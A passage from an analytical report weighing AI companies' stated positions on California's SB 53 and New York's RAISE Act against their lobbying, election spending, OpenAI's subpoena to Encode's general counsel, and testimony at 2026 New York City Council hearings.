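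Anthropic's support for Bores is ambiguous in the same way. In June 2025 its policy chief, Jack Clark, publicly criticised Bores's bill, the RAISE Act. A year later, a network that Anthropic helped fund spent $13 million trying to elect him to Congress. Anthropic may have come to value the state law, and may also have wanted an ally on federal legislation, which it had always preferred. By October it was circulating a draft federal bill that would have overridden much of the RAISE Act, so the second motive is at least as likely.

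Meta's spending is the hardest to interpret. The company announced a super PAC for California elections in August 2025, while legislators were still considering SB 53, and another for state races elsewhere the following month. It said it would back candidates who favoured AI development. Soon afterwards, when SB 53 had been signed, Meta called it "a positive step". Politico reported in May 2026 that super PACs backed by Meta and Google had together spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature.

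Those sums would give any California legislator a reason to worry about offending either company. But the companies spent the money on candidates with views on many subjects, including taxes and children's use of social media. To learn what Meta and Google wanted on frontier safety, one would have to compare how the candidates they supported and opposed had voted on SB 53, and even then the companies' other motives would remain unknown.

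The Future of Life Institute lists Meta as having opposed the RAISE Act through affiliated groups, including Tech:NYC and the AI Alliance. The claim is plausible because Meta is a member of these groups, but it is an inference from what the groups did.

### OpenAI's subpoena to Nathan Calvin

OpenAI's conduct towards one of SB 53's main advocates also bears on its claim that it never opposed the bill. In August 2025, while the legislature was considering the bill, OpenAI served a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) on Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode.

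That October, after Newsom had signed the law, Calvin wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had brought the subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. The subpoena demanded his private messages about SB 53 with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin accused OpenAI of using its legal fight with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on X that the subpoena was part of OpenAI's legal fight with Musk, who had sued over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, and Kwon said this raised reasonable questions about who funded Encode and whether it was working with OpenAI's competitors. Calvin denied that Musk funded the organisation.

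Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about funding, but less well for the demand for messages about SB 53, a bill that had no part in Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI could argue that the messages might have revealed a rival's involvement in Encode's work. But asking about Encode's donors and its contacts with Musk would have been more direct, and would not have exposed what legislators had discussed with a supporter of the bill.

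Politico later wrote that OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin "over his work on California's new AI safety law", which presents his interpretation as fact. The timing and scope of the demand support that interpretation, but they do not prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone. Whatever the motive, the subpoena gave a small organisation legal work in the last weeks of the campaign for SB 53. That is hard to reconcile with Kwon's description of OpenAI as having only offered comments on harmonisation.

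### Questions from the New York City Council

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta about the dangers of AI. The hearing lasted ten hours, and 106 people spoke, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026). The companies sent senior staff, including Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, and Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists all four people they sent.

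A common criticism is that all four companies lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year, then suddenly supported it a month after Hochul signed it. *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, says this reversal drew sharp questions at the hearing, but gives no source for the lobbying beyond common knowledge.

The claim is too sweeping. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the RAISE Act on the day Governor Hochul signed it, not a month later, and by then she had agreed to replace most of its text. The claim is closest to the truth for OpenAI, which tried to weaken the bill before praising the result. There is no good evidence that Anthropic campaigned against it for a year. Bloomberg Government reported that Meta and Alphabet spent money lobbying on bills like this one, but what they asked for is not public, and neither is known to have supported the act later.

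The council also pressed the four companies on when they would stop. 張 reports that none would commit to automatically holding back a model that had not passed independent safety tests, and that they mostly avoided saying whether they should be legally liable for harm. When Speaker Julie Menin asked for the probability of a catastrophe, Dwyer said she did not know and did not think it mattered whether it was 1% or 20%, because no such risk was acceptable. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that she said companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case for keeping them under human control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

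Dwyer's principle is stricter than the release ban in the June RAISE Act in that it applies before training. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the case was strong enough, and it had lobbied Hochul to copy a California law that contained no release ban. The company may have changed its mind since, but it could have shown this by accepting an outside test as a condition of release.

Anthropic's refusal is easier to reconcile with what it says. In June it had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and a company can want a rule that binds all its competitors without wanting to follow it alone. Graham told the council that state and local governments had a role in regulating AI. He did not have to say whether that role included blocking a release, a power Anthropic has said should be left to the federal government.

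Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, did not attend. Weeks earlier, Musk had joined Amodei and Altman in saying that AI development needed to slow down. The council then issued a subpoena, its first on record against a private party (New York City Council's *Press Releases*). At a second hearing on 16 October, a former employee, Devin Kim, testified that only three of the company's 200 technical staff had worked on AI safety training. Kim has a grievance against the company, which he says fired him for raising safety concerns, but its representative testified under oath that she was unaware of his allegations (BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*).

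### Company by company

| Organisation | Stated position | Does its conduct match? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants binding rules, preferably federal | Mostly supports it: $20 million of company money for a group that favours regulation |
| OpenAI | Says it has supported SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Contradicts it for 2025, when it sought to avoid or weaken both; leaves it open for 2026 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | States should not regulate model development | Supports it: money for advertising, lobbying and a super PAC |
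| Meta | Supports "balanced AI regulation" | Leaves it open: company money for state elections, with no clear link to either law |
| Google | No clear position on either law | Leaves it open: lobbying and election money, but no public position to test |
| SpaceXAI | No known position on either law; Musk favours a slowdown | Leaves it open on the laws; avoiding the council fits badly with Musk's call |

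The entry for OpenAI would be harsher if Brockman's money counted as the company's. In the month before the primary, OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill stricter than the RAISE Act while Brockman, its president, was helping to fund attacks on the man who wrote that act. OpenAI may have had no say in how he spent his money, but a legislator deciding whether to sponsor the next AI safety bill would have had reason to give more weight to the $8 million than to the endorsement.
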